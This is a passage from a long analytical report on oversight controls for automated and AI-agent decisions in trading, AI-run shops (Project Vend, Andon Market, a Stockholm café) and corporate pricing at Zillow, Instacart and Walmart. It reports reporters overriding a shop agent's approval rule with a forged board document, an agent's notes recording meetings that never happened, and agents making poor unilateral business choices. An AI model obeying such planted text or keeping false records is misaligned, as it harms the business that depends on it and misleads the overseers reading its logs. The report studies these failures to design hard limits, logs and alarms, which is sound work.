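The European Commission adds in the regulation's introduction that a firm should always know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for an order, so that it can withdraw orders effectively. Knight's staff lacked this information when they saw the account filling up. A log that identifies the source of each action is therefore part of the stop mechanism, because it lets staff shut off the faulty program without stopping the others.

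In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, explains how it wants national authorities to supervise these duties. Firms must retest an algorithm after every material change, and they must timestamp, approve and record each one. ESMA suggests that they consider retesting after retraining a machine learning component or altering the logic of a kill switch. It also warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to an untested material change.

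According to the briefing, human approval does not exempt a firm from the rules. Some firms argue that they do not trade by algorithm because a trader authorises the orders, but ESMA answers that the algorithm has still determined the price, timing or quantity. By the same reasoning, a company that has a person sign off each of its agent's proposals would still need limits and tests for the agent.

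ESMA also makes the firm fully responsible for algorithms it gets from outside suppliers. The firm must be able to suspend such an algorithm unconditionally, without the supplier's consent or help. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four autonomous products. An investment firm could trade with one of these products only if it had its own way to cut the product off.

After a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022, ESMA and the national authorities reviewed in 2024 how firms apply the pre-trade controls that EU rules require. They found that most investment firms had built these controls into their trading, but that practices often differed and were "not always robust". The review suggests that legal duties get firms to install controls, but that the quality of those controls remains uneven more than a decade after Knight. The briefing ESMA issued following the review is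 non-binding.

### Regulators on AI agents in finance

Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI, as the law firm Macfarlanes points out, but ESMA expects firms to cover AI's influence on their algorithms in the annual self-assessment. Firms should also be able to explain how AI affects an algorithm's decisions, according to the law firm Linklaters. That may be difficult for an agent built on a language model, because its decisions do not follow from a written formula.

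The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US brokers, added AI agents to its annual oversight report in December 2025. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) summarises the regulator's suggestions for generative AI in general, which include logging prompts and outputs, tracking which version of a model a firm used and when, and having people check regularly for errors. For agents, FINRA advises firms to consider whether they need further controls, such as restricting access and tracking the agent's actions, according to the consultancy iason.

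*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, by FINRA executive Greg Ruppert, repeats the report's list of risks. Agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users intended, or reason in so many steps that the outcome is hard to trace. These risks correspond, in order, to a lack of review thresholds, hard limits and audit logs. The list does not include failure to stop an agent, although failure to stop its trading system cost Knight the most money.

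Ruppert also describes six types of agent that brokers are beginning to explore, including ones that devise trading strategies and carry out the trades. His post, which FINRA published on 27 January 2026 (Orrick, *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services*, 2026), creates no new rules, but existing rules already cover much of what trading agents do. The market access rule applies to orders regardless of what produced them, so an AI agent's order at a US broker has to pass the same capital and error checks as one from SMARS. FINRA gives no figures on how many brokers use trading agents or how well they control them, so its statements are weak evidence on whether deployment is ahead of controls.

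Other US authorities have been slower to address agents specifically. Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC's chairman for the agency's view of agentic trading on retail brokerage platforms, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*. The SEC's examination priorities of October 2026 cover AI more generally. Examiners will check whether firms' use of AI fits their existing supervisory duties and whether their controls match what they tell investors, according to the National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026).

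The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which sets international standards for financial regulation, has made the clearest statement on review thresholds. The FSB (2026) published draft guidance for consultation in June. Reuters reported that the draft was non-binding and called for human approval of high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain amounts. In the final version of 15 October, the FSB asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

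The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms could treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This is compatible with the CMA's view that a business is responsible for its agent as it is for an employee, because the CMA was describing who is responsible, while the FSB was describing how to supervise agents. The FSB's final report, as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), adds that an agent's actions can change when it gets new tools or prompts. Under ESMA's standard for trading algorithms, such a change could well be a reason to retest the agent.

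The UK's Financial Conduct Authority is mainly concerned about agents that move money, arrange loans or invest rather than only give information. It expects firms to understand how much autonomy their systems have and which controls those systems need in real time and under stress, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplied the system.

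### How far the comparison with trading holds

Software can check a share order easily because every order has the same few fields, such as stock, quantity and price. At Knight, a program could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The SEC found that Knight had no such control. Software can also check parts of a refund, for example by blocking a second refund on the same purchase or one larger than the customer paid. But a refund based on a misread policy would not show up in a count, as Knight's excess orders would have.

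An email to a supplier is much harder to check. If an agent writes that the shop will take 400 cases at the usual price, the commitment is in a sentence rather than a field that a program can compare with a limit. Software can check the hours and headcount in a staff roster because the format is regular, but it can't account for a manager's promise to give someone the weekend off unless that promise is in the data.

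Trading firms also have an obvious place to check orders, because orders reach an exchange through a broker with market access. The SEC calls these brokers gatekeepers. Refunds are similar if they all go through one payment system. An agent that deals with suppliers, however, might use email, a chat tool and the suppliers' own websites, and each would need its own control. A company can make these orders easier to check by replacing the agent's email with an ordering tool that has fields for the supplier, item, quantity and price. The company could then check them in a similar way to share orders, but the agent would lose some flexibility.

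The difference in reversibility between trades and other business actions is smaller than it first appears. A firm can cancel an order only until it executes, and Knight's orders led to 4 million completed trades. A company has no similar window to cancel a refund or an email unless it builds in a delay. A manager can correct a roster at any time, but that doesn't help an employee who has already come in for a cancelled shift.

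Trading losses are also easy to measure as they happen. A position has a market price, so a dollar limit can trip automatically. A shop can keep a similar running total of refunds, but it has no such total for offended suppliers or badly staffed shifts and would have to rely on indirect signs such as complaints.

The refund agent in the invented shop example made one wrong payment a minute, while Knight made almost 90,000 trades a minute. At that slower pace, a supervisor who gets a warning can realistically stop the agent before the damage is large, and can also review some of its actions before they take effect. The EU AI Act relies on this kind of human intervention when it requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system. Fast trading has to rely mainly on hard limits because nobody could approve each order in time.

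The trading rules therefore apply best to actions that have an amount and leave the company's systems through a single point, such as refunds and purchase orders. For free text and decisions that depend on unrecorded circumstances, a company can still adopt the requirements to test changes and have a stop mechanism ready, but it will need people to judge the content.

### Why Knight's release got ahead of its controls

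At Knight, changing the router was much easier than improving the controls on it. A technician could put new code on a live server without anyone else's approval, and Knight began live trading with the new router code five days after first installing it. The written description of the controls required compliance, business and technology staff to work together. Their first full draft, in September 2011, left out a major trading group. They added the desk responsible for the $7.5 million loss only in July 2012, the month Knight began installing the new code. Staff had to spend considerable time finding what was missing from the document before they could evaluate any controls, and in their reviews they never considered whether the router needed protection against its own faults. More than a year after the market access rule took effect, Knight's $2 million account limit still could not stop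 an order.

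## Shops run by an AI agent: Project Vend and Andon Market

Running a shop involves many more kinds of decisions than routing share orders, and few of them fit into fields that a program can check. Since 2025, the AI developer Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, have put agents in charge of small shops that sell real goods to paying customers. One of these shops has human employees. The trials are the best-documented case of one agent setting prices, ordering stock and managing people, though most of the detail comes from the two companies, which both benefit from the publicity.

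### The shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first trial. For about a month in the spring of 2025, an agent nicknamed Claudius, based on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set prices in the checkout system, decided when to reorder and used Slack to answer customers, who were Anthropic employees.

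Claudius's emails to wholesalers went instead to Andon Labs, whose staff posed as the wholesaler without telling the agent and restocked the shop. These staff handled every order, but only to fill it. The steepest fall in the shop's value came from a large purchase of metal cubes, which Claudius then offered for less than it had paid.

Customers talked the agent, Claudius, into numerous discount codes, and some got a tungsten cube or a bag of chips for free. One employee questioned the 25% staff discount because 99% of the shop's customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It also passed up a profit when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, promising only to keep the request in mind.

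If the checkout software had rejected any price below cost, the shop could not have sold the cubes at a loss, whatever customers wrote to the agent. A hard limit like this would not have helped with the soft drink, because the agent took no action there that software could block.

The trial also showed that an agent's own notes can be unreliable as an audit log. On 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and the next day it said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer. Its notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place.

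### Procedures that helped, and an approver that mostly said yes

The second phase went better. Weeks with a loss had largely disappeared by its later stages, and the business had expanded to New York and London, according to Anthropic's December report, *Project Vend* (2025). Anthropic had switched to newer models, given the agent software for tracking customers and orders, and let it see what each item had cost. Claudius could also create payment links to collect payment before ordering something unusual. Anthropic still withheld the ability to pay suppliers so that the agent would always check with a person before buying.

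Because several of these changes overlapped, the trial does not show the separate effect of each. Anthropic counts mandatory procedures among the most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius's prompt now required it to research the price and delivery time before quoting either. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic.

Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Its rules required its approval for all financial decisions, which in effect created a review threshold with an AI model as the approver. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But while Seymour turned down over 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers, it granted about eight times as many. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Some of the generosity had therefore moved to a more expensive form, since a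 refund gives up all of a sale's revenue, while a discount gives up only part.

Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite its AI chief executive, which was responsible for approving the shopkeeper's decisions. It was a poor check on the shopkeeper because both agents used the same model and had many of the same blind spots. A second agent could still be useful for a narrower job, such as comparing a quote with the purchase price, although ordinary software can do that too.

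People caught several mistakes that both agents missed or that Claudius made alone. The agents were ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a staff member as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, and another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire. These employees happened to be reading the Slack channel, and no control had sent them the cases.

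### The Wall Street Journal machine

Anthropic's staff grew tired of testing Claudius, so the company handed a machine to reporters at the Wall Street Journal. The reporters gave the agents a forged document saying the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius and Seymour discussed it, Seymour accepted it, and everything became free, according to the newspaper's account as quoted on Hacker News. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* says the machine went bankrupt after the reporters got it to give away its entire stock.

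The approval rule failed because it existed only as text that an agent applied, and other text could override it. Anthropic had not added special defences against manipulation in either phase, so the result is weak evidence of how a hardened product would perform. A hard limit on prices in the checkout software would have held despite the forged document. Newsroom testers are more persistent than most customers, but any shop that gives refunds or discounts by chat will attract some people who try to manipulate it.

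### What Luna may do without asking

Andon Labs gave an AI agent much more control at Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district that opened on 1 April 2026. It gave the agent, Luna, a $100,000 budget, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the goods, set prices and opening hours, held about 20 job interviews and planned the shifts. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* adds that Luna works through security cameras, email, a phone line and the card. The card removed a check that Anthropic had kept in the office shop, where a person had to make each purchase.

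*On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, gives the clearest description of Luna's authority. It says that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input. In one week, Luna approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, deals to sell art on commission and changes to employees' schedules, all without a person's prior approval. It turns to "the Board", meaning the people at the lab, when a tool breaks, when it lacks a capability or when it is unsure about strategy. Because Luna decides when to ask, this is not a review threshold. The account also comes from the agent rather than from a log.

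The lab also uses software that continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its prompt and alerts the lab when Luna breaks a rule, and staff can then step in through Slack, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). This software can detect only breaches of rules in the prompt. Luna wrote the staff handbook after the shop opened, so ignoring it would not have set off an alert unless somebody had copied the handbook into the prompt.

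The spending cap may also have been only an instruction. According to SFist (2026), the task's only parameters were to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit, which does not suggest that the card would refuse a payment over that amount. The lab could presumably have cancelled the card, which would have stopped purchases quickly while leaving the agent able to talk to staff and customers.

The strongest protection for employees is legal rather than technical. Andon Labs formally employs everyone who works in the shop, guarantees their pay, and says it would intervene if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. According to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), a German trade report that draws on Spiegel Online, the company has had to intervene several times because Luna did not reliably consider employment law unless employees raised it. Success, a business magazine, states that Luna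 set women's pay $2 an hour below that of a man it hired. That would be a serious failure, but the claim needs better evidence than one sentence in a magazine. A person could easily check such decisions by approving each job offer.

Andon Labs does not see such approvals as a lasting solution. Its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage", and in its launch announcement, quoted by blooloop, the company predicts that people will not be able to stay in the loop. The small number of approvals at the shop fits this view.

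### Results after five months

According to etailment, a little over $60,000 of the budget remained by September 2026, and sales had reached about $20,000. TIME magazine put the balance at $61,186, according to The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026).

These figures probably understate the cost of running the shop. The balance had fallen by $38,814 and sales had brought in about $20,000, so the shop could have spent roughly $58,800. Rent of $7,500 a month would take $37,500 of that over five months, leaving about $21,300 for stock, fittings and the wages of two or three employees. That looks too little, so Andon Labs probably pays some of the bills from other funds. Andon Labs also has to pay Anthropic about $20,000 to use Claude.

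Some of the losses came from ordinary buying and pricing mistakes. Luna bought too many candles, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. It priced a history of the atomic bomb at $48, though the book normally costs $25. None of these decisions was large enough to reach a review threshold of, say, $500, and a person approving each one might have let most of them pass. Someone who checked the shelves weekly would have been more likely to notice the excess candles.

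SFist reports that Luna failed to schedule anyone for the opening, while The Next Web reports that it lost the rota the next day and emailed every employee to ask for someone to come in.

In June, two members of a digital psychiatry group tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline, but the employee in the shop could not take their money because nobody had authorised staff to accept payment. They spent about two weeks arranging the purchase by email, and the mugs arrived broken. If the shop cannot sell a mug without the agent, stopping the agent also closes the shop, so the owner has a reason to hesitate before stopping it. A till that employees could operate by hand would remove that reason.

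### How the dismissal came about

On 14 August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. It called this the first known case of an AI boss firing a person. TIME covered it the same day in an article by Perrigo (2026), in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*. The shop's logs, as Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* and The Indian Express relay them, show this sequence:

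1. The lab asked Luna whether the shop had basic workplace rules. It had none, so Luna wrote a handbook. Under its attendance policy, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could bring a formal written warning, and more lateness after that could bring shorter hours or dismissal.
2. One employee began to arrive late almost every day, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late on a Sunday when nobody else was working. The handbook had dropped out of the agent's working memory. Luna excused each incident and gave no warning.
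3. The lab asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a documented verbal warning, on the grounds that no formal step was on file.
4. A staff member at the lab replied that conversations about the lateness had already taken place, mentioned other problems on the employee's shifts and asked Luna to think about "if this is really the right fit".
5. Luna recommended parting ways with the employee. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

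Lukas Petersson, the lab's co-founder and chief executive, conceded to TIME that the staff member had asked a leading question. The lab supplied new evidence, hinted at the answer and then approved it, which reverses the usual order of a review threshold. The lab's review did guard against an unlawful dismissal, but it could hardly serve as an independent check on a conclusion the lab had steered the agent towards.

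The case also shows that a log needs to include the conversations that led to a decision. An entry that recorded only Luna's recommendation and the lab's approval would suggest that the agent had made the decision and people had merely confirmed it. TIME could correct that impression because the lab shared the messages that preceded the recommendation. Luna, in turn, had no record of the earlier conversations with the employee and had to rely on the lab's account of them.

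Luna could have acted much earlier under its own rule. Only six of the 23 shifts started on time, so the third late arrival came by the ninth shift at the latest. A simple counter linked to the time clock could have reported it to a person then, or soon afterwards if the first three late arrivals were more than 30 days apart. But the policy covered only "unexcused" lateness, and Luna's replies may have excused it. When the employee promised to arrive at 10:45 one morning, Luna said that was no problem, and the employee clocked in at 11:08.

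Andon Labs then replayed the dismissal with seven leading AI models. It said on X that most models would have done the same, presumably based on this test. If the replay included the leading question, the result mainly shows that models tend to follow a manager's hint. A more useful test would omit the hint and count how many late arrivals occur before each model raises the issue itself.

Luna was lenient with other employees too. In July, another message announced a half-hour delay, but the shop opened 91 minutes late. News Anyway reports that Luna, by then using the newer model Claude Fable 5, logged the incident as "no issue". etailment counts 27 late arrivals without a warning, presumably by more than one person.

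Luna was stricter when an employee wrote that they were leaving the shop during a shift. It told them to come straight back, checked the front-door camera and recorded a significant performance issue for the Board. One message is enough to recognize an open, empty shop as an emergency, but noticing a pattern of lateness requires remembering the previous weeks.

### Where the accounts differ

The reports agree on the 17 late arrivals and the lab's intervention but conflict on several other points. The Next Web says Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months. But in the log Mint quotes, Luna noted that there was no earlier formal step on file. The log is the better evidence, and The Next Web may have attributed the lab's own conversations to Luna.

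Reports also differ on those conversations. Mint calls them formal, while The Indian Express, following TIME, writes of several offline conversations. The difference affects whether the dismissal followed the handbook, which put a formal written warning before dismissal. A talk in the shop would not clearly count as a written warning.

The Next Web also names the model as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Luna used at launch, but Andon Labs says Luna was running Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of the dismissal. The largest disagreement is over who made the decision. Andon Labs wrote on X that "Luna decided", but Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store* reports that the agent needed regular steering and did not reach the decision entirely on its own, and the logs support Mint's version.

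### The café that stopped buying food

Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm through an agent called Mona, which hired the baristas and plans the menu. The café was still losing money in November 2026, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese news report. During the summer, after noticing that the café was throwing away unsold pastries, Mona stopped ordering any fresh food. The only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. A barista said that lunchtime customers asked for food, left and said they would not return. The lab had meanwhile moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model.

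A review threshold would not have caught the missing pastry orders, because it applies only to orders the agent tries to place. An audit log might show a long run of days without a pastry order, but only to someone looking for it. A threshold would also not have caught the agent's failure to act on late arrivals in San Francisco or the missed $100 soft drink sale in Anthropic's office. To catch failures to act, a company needs alarms triggered by the state of the business, such as an empty display case at noon or a third late arrival in a month.

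### What a staged shop can show about ordinary firms

These trials are good evidence that certain failures can happen. They cover only a handful of shops, whose models, tools and prompts kept changing, so they are a poor guide to how often those failures happen. Andon Market alone had used at least three models by July. Petersson expects the leniency to fade because developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly, and he points to tests in which more ruthless models made more profit. A company that uses the shop's record to predict how its own agent will treat staff next year could be badly wrong.

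The people running the trials also had unusual reasons to tolerate losses. The lab's founders did not expect the shop to be lucrative, and a strange failure brings them publicity and something to study. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the start-up. That is a fair warning that the lab may choose its stories for publicity, and its attention-grabbing claim that "Luna decided" went further than the logs justify. But the lab also gave TIME the logs that weakened the claim, which it would have withheld if publicity were its only aim.

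Because these shops were closely observed, it is uncertain whether ordinary firms would do better or worse. At Andon Market, the lateness went on for months even though a specialist team could read the agent's messages, but the team may have held back to see what Luna would do. A retailer with one supervisor for fifty shops would probably notice later. But an owner who depends on the shop's income would probably not leave a café without food from summer to November. Most companies also seem unlikely to give one agent this much authority, since few in Grant Thornton's survey let agents make high-stakes decisions without review.

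The employee at Andon Market had a contract with a company that expected its agent to fail. Ordinary employers would have less room to experiment with staff. They could not treat a wrongful dismissal as a research result, and in the EU, using AI to manage workers may count as high-risk. Felix Carson, a remaining colleague at Andon Market, told TIME that he found working for an AI boss "nauseating" but needed the work.

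### Why authority came before control

Andon Labs gave Luna broad authority from the first day because it wanted to find out what would go wrong, and approving dozens of decisions a day would have spoiled the test. The risk was limited because the budget was small and the lab guaranteed the wages. Its controls covered rule-breaking and dismissal, where a mistake could bring legal trouble, and left routine management to Luna. Anthropic gave its agent less authority in the second phase of its office trial. That agent could not pay suppliers, so a person had to make each purchase.

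In September 2026, Andon Labs announced that it was opening its platform to others, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A business that adopts the platform will have its own customers and payroll at stake and will need to decide who reads the alerts and who can run the till when the agent is off.

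## Automated pricing and buying at large companies: Zillow, Instacart and Walmart

Large companies make far more pricing and buying decisions than their staff could approve one by one. Three of them have involved people at different points in the process. At the property website Zillow, managers reportedly raised offers for houses by a percentage across whole markets. On the grocery delivery service Instacart, retailers took part in price tests, and software decided which shopper saw which price. Walmart uses software from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within a range of terms that people set beforehand. Zillow and Instacart used automated systems rather than AI agents. Pactum's software is closer to an agent because it responds to suppliers' offers and can conclude deals.

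### How Zillow Offers priced a house

Zillow Offers bought houses directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them. Zillow launched it in April 2018 and announced its closure in November 2021. Offers started from the Zestimate, Zillow's statistical estimate of what a home is currently worth. Investors later sued Zillow for misleading them about the business, and the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022) summarises their account of the original process:

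1. An owner who liked the Zestimate asked Zillow for an offer.
2. A pricing expert adjusted the Zestimate and sent Zillow a recommendation.
3. Computer models estimated how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in that time.
4. Zillow made an initial offer.

If the owner accepted, renovation teams estimated the cost of repairs and Zillow subtracted that cost from the final bid, according to *When Strength Turns Into Weakness*, a teaching case on the closure (Gudigantala and Mehrotra, 2024).

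The pricing expert was needed because Zillow's estimates can be far from the sale price. Zillow has reported a median error of 7.49% for homes that are not on the market, so half of those estimates miss by more than that, or about $30,000 on a $400,000 house. The errors would not cancel out over many purchases, because owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high than one that is too low. Zillow also measures the error against a sale on the same day, whereas Zillow Offers had to predict what a house would sell for later, after renovation.

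### Project Ketchup

In 2019, Zillow set a target of $20 billion in annual revenue from its home-buying business within three to five years, which meant buying about 5,000 houses a month. It bought 4,162 in all of 2020, when the pandemic interrupted purchases. In February 2021, it began using the Zestimate as its initial offer in some markets, without a pricing expert. It also started a programme to buy faster, known internally as Project Ketchup. Gudigantala and Mehrotra write that under this programme Zillow prevented its experts from changing the algorithm's values and asked them to stop questioning those values. Zillow also cut its fee to sellers to 1%, when its rival Opendoor charged 5%.

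The investors allege that Zillow also added "overlays", increases on top of the price that the algorithm and the analysts had reached. According to the 2022 order, these averaged 4% to 8% across all markets from about the start of June to August 2021. The 2024 order in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc*, from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, describes purchasing managers raising offers by as much as 7%. Both orders repeat the investors' claims and do not establish that they are true.

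Purchases rose quickly:

| Quarter of 2021 | Houses bought | Houses sold |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 3,805 | 2,086 |
| Third | 9,680 | 3,032 |

Over those six months, Zillow's stock of unsold houses grew by 8,367. Zillow tried to save money by paying contractors less for renovations, but many turned the work down, so houses waited longer for repairs.

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, mainly blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices, but the overlays could have been just as important. Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million in the third quarter, or roughly $31,000 for each house bought in the quarter, because it had paid more for houses than it now expected to sell them for. It was planning to sell about 7,000 houses for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, and an overlay of 4% to 8% on such a house comes to between $16,000 and $32,000. If the overlays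 applied to most of the houses, they could account for between half and all of the write-down. They may have applied to fewer, since the alleged increases ran only until August. But Gudigantala and Mehrotra point out that competitors faced the same housing market without comparable losses, which also suggests that forecasting was not the whole problem.

People therefore still influenced Zillow's prices, but through a percentage applied to thousands of houses. An expert who knew that a house backed onto a noisy road could no longer lower the offer for it.

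### A guardrail that blocked nothing

In September 2021, Zillow's chief operating officer, Jeremy Wacksman, told an investment conference that the company wanted its return on each house to stay within a "guardrail" of plus or minus 2%. The return in the second quarter was 5.76%. The guardrail was a target for average results, and no software enforced it by refusing offers.

Zillow's average profit per house was also a late signal, because it counted only the houses sold in the quarter. It remained positive through the third quarter of 2021 while thousands of more expensive houses sat unsold. A hard limit on the offer, such as a maximum percentage above the expert's valuation, would have applied at the time of purchase, but it would have helped only if the managers under pressure to buy more houses could not raise it.

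Zillow confirmed on 18 October 2021 that it had stopped making new acquisitions for the rest of the year. When it announced its third-quarter results, it nevertheless expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, primarily on houses it still expected to buy in that quarter. Many of these were presumably houses it had already agreed to buy, and stopping new offers did not release it from those agreements. The fourth-quarter losses would bring the total to as much as $569 million.

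Outsiders could not tell how much of an offer came from the algorithm. Zillow told investors that better pricing models and strong demand had increased its purchases. In the appeal ruling reproduced in Zillow (2026), the company contends that it did not reveal the manual overlays until 9 and 17 November 2021, after it had announced the closure. An audit log that separately recorded the model's estimate, the expert's change and the market-wide increase would let an auditor work out which had caused the overpayment.

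The lawsuit continues. The appeals court let the investors proceed as a class in September 2025, and in June 2026 Zillow asked the U.S. Supreme Court to review that ruling (docket for *Zillow Group, Inc. v. Jaeger*, 2026). The request does not cover whether Zillow overpaid. Several large organisations had filed briefs supporting Zillow by August, according to Real Estate News (2026).

### What the Instacart investigation measured

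In 2022, Instacart bought Eversight, whose software runs pricing experiments. It advertised the software to retailers as a way to raise sales by 1% to 3%, and told them shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment". When a retailer joined a test, the software varied the prices and measured what people bought.

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports an investigation by the advocacy group, Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union, a journalism non-profit. In each of five tests in September 2025, volunteers filled the same Instacart basket from the same store at the same time. The tests covered three Safeway and two Target stores in four cities, with 18 to 20 products in each basket. The volunteers sent in screenshots and did not complete the purchase. Of the 437 participants, 193 supplied data complete enough to analyse.

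The main results were:

- About 74% of the items appeared at more than one price, and some at as many as five.
- For the items that varied, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest. The largest gap was 23%.
- The total for an identical basket varied by about 7%.

At one Safeway in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper.

The volunteers were not representative of the US population, but this hardly weakens the finding that different people saw different prices, because the screenshots show it directly. The 74% figure comes from at most 100 combinations of product and store, so it is not an estimate for everything Instacart sells. The investigators warned that the variation could amount to $1,200 a year for a family of four, but a family would lose that much only if it always got the most expensive basket and would otherwise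 have got the cheapest. If the software assigned prices at random in each test, a family would get high prices in some tests and low prices in others.

The investigators also tested whether age, race, gender, income or earlier use of Instacart explained who paid more, and found only small differences that were not statistically significant. This supports random assignment but does not prove it, because 193 people across five stores are too few to reveal a modest difference between groups, and the investigators had no shopping history for the Safeway tests.

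### Instacart's reply and what it ended

Instacart replied that only ten retail partners ran such tests, all of which already charged a markup on its service. It said the tests were short-term, randomised and used no personal demographic data, according to Briefly's *Study shows that Instacart was charging different amounts for the same items*, a copy of an Engadget report. The findings are compatible with this reply. They show price variation at six chains, fewer than the ten Instacart gave: Safeway, Target and, in a smaller check in November, Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts.

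Fortune (2025) reported that Instacart wanted the tests to show retailers what customers would pay, much as a chain charges different prices in different branches. A customer in a branch can compare the shelf price with a nearby shop's, but an Instacart shopper could not see that someone else was being offered the same eggs for 80 cents less.

On 22 December 2025, 13 days after the investigators published their findings, Instacart immediately ended retailers' price tests on its platform. According to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, the company said retailers and brands could still test promotions and discounts on shoppers. That exception could be large, because the investigators had compared prices after discounts. Two people could still pay different amounts for the same eggs if only one of them received a test discount. A software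 rule that showed everyone shopping at a store at the same moment the same final price would close this gap, but Instacart did not promise one.

Instacart stopped the tests quickly, which shows that it could have done so at any time. It had no reason to stop earlier because the shoppers who might have objected did not know about the tests.

### Records that would explain a customer's price

A screenshot proves what a shopper saw but not why. To settle that, an outsider such as a regulator would need at least these records:

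| Record | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| The retailer's own price and any markup | Did the difference arise before the test? |
| The test's dates, stores and permitted prices | Was this shopper in a test, and how far could the price move? |
| The method of assigning prices and the data it read | Did chance or personal data decide? |
| The assignments of all shoppers in the test | Did some groups get higher prices in practice? |
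| Discounts applied at checkout | Did a promotion cause the difference? |
| The person who approved the test, and when | Who is responsible for it? |

The fourth record is easy to overlook because one customer's entry can look random. Someone would need the full set to see, for instance, that tests with higher prices ran mostly in stores where people had few alternatives. The records might also be in several places, since the retailer supplies the product's price, a brand may pay for a promotion and Instacart's software makes the assignment. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked Instacart in January 2026 about its agreements with 14 retailers and brands, including Costco, Target and Coca-Cola. A company using an agent to change prices would need the same records, plus the information the agent had read before each change.

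### How Walmart's software negotiates with suppliers

A retailer like Walmart has thousands of small suppliers whose terms its buyers rarely have time to renegotiate. Pactum's software contacts these suppliers and negotiates discounts, payment dates and other terms through a chat interface. Walmart was a Pactum customer by 2021, according to Fortune (2021).

According to Pactum's *Capture savings your team could never reach*, the customer's purchasing team sets the rules, limits and escalation conditions before the software contacts anyone, and can set different limits for each region or type of goods. The software may accept any deal within the limits and passes anything outside them to the team. In Pactum's example, the software asks a supplier for a 2% discount, the supplier offers 1.5%, and the software accepts because 1.5% is within the buyer's range. Pactum says it records every offer,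 counter-offer and decision.

The early results for Walmart also come largely from Pactum. In 2023, Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* relayed Pactum's statement that Walmart had negotiated with 2,000 suppliers simultaneously and saved 3% on average. About 75% of suppliers reportedly preferred the chatbot to a person, and Pactum now gives 82% for a Walmart campaign on payment terms. Both preference figures may be too high, because suppliers who ignored the chatbot may not have been asked. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* reports that suppliers in general are less enthusiastic. They want to compete on more than price, and those without a contract often suspect that a buyer uses automated negotiation only to put pressure on its existing suppliers.

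Walmart still uses Pactum's software on a large scale to negotiate payment terms and price discounts, according to Procurement Magazine (2026). Pactum says it manages $55 billion of spending for more than 50 large companies but gives no separate figure for Walmart.

### Reviewing the range instead of each deal

An invented retailer buys $100,000 of goods a year from each of 1,000 small suppliers and pays them after 60 days. Its purchasing team is willing to pay after 30 days in return for a discount, and lets the software accept any discount of 1% or more. Borrowing costs the retailer 6% a year, so paying one supplier 30 days sooner costs it:

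*$100,000 × 6% × 30/365 ≈ $493*

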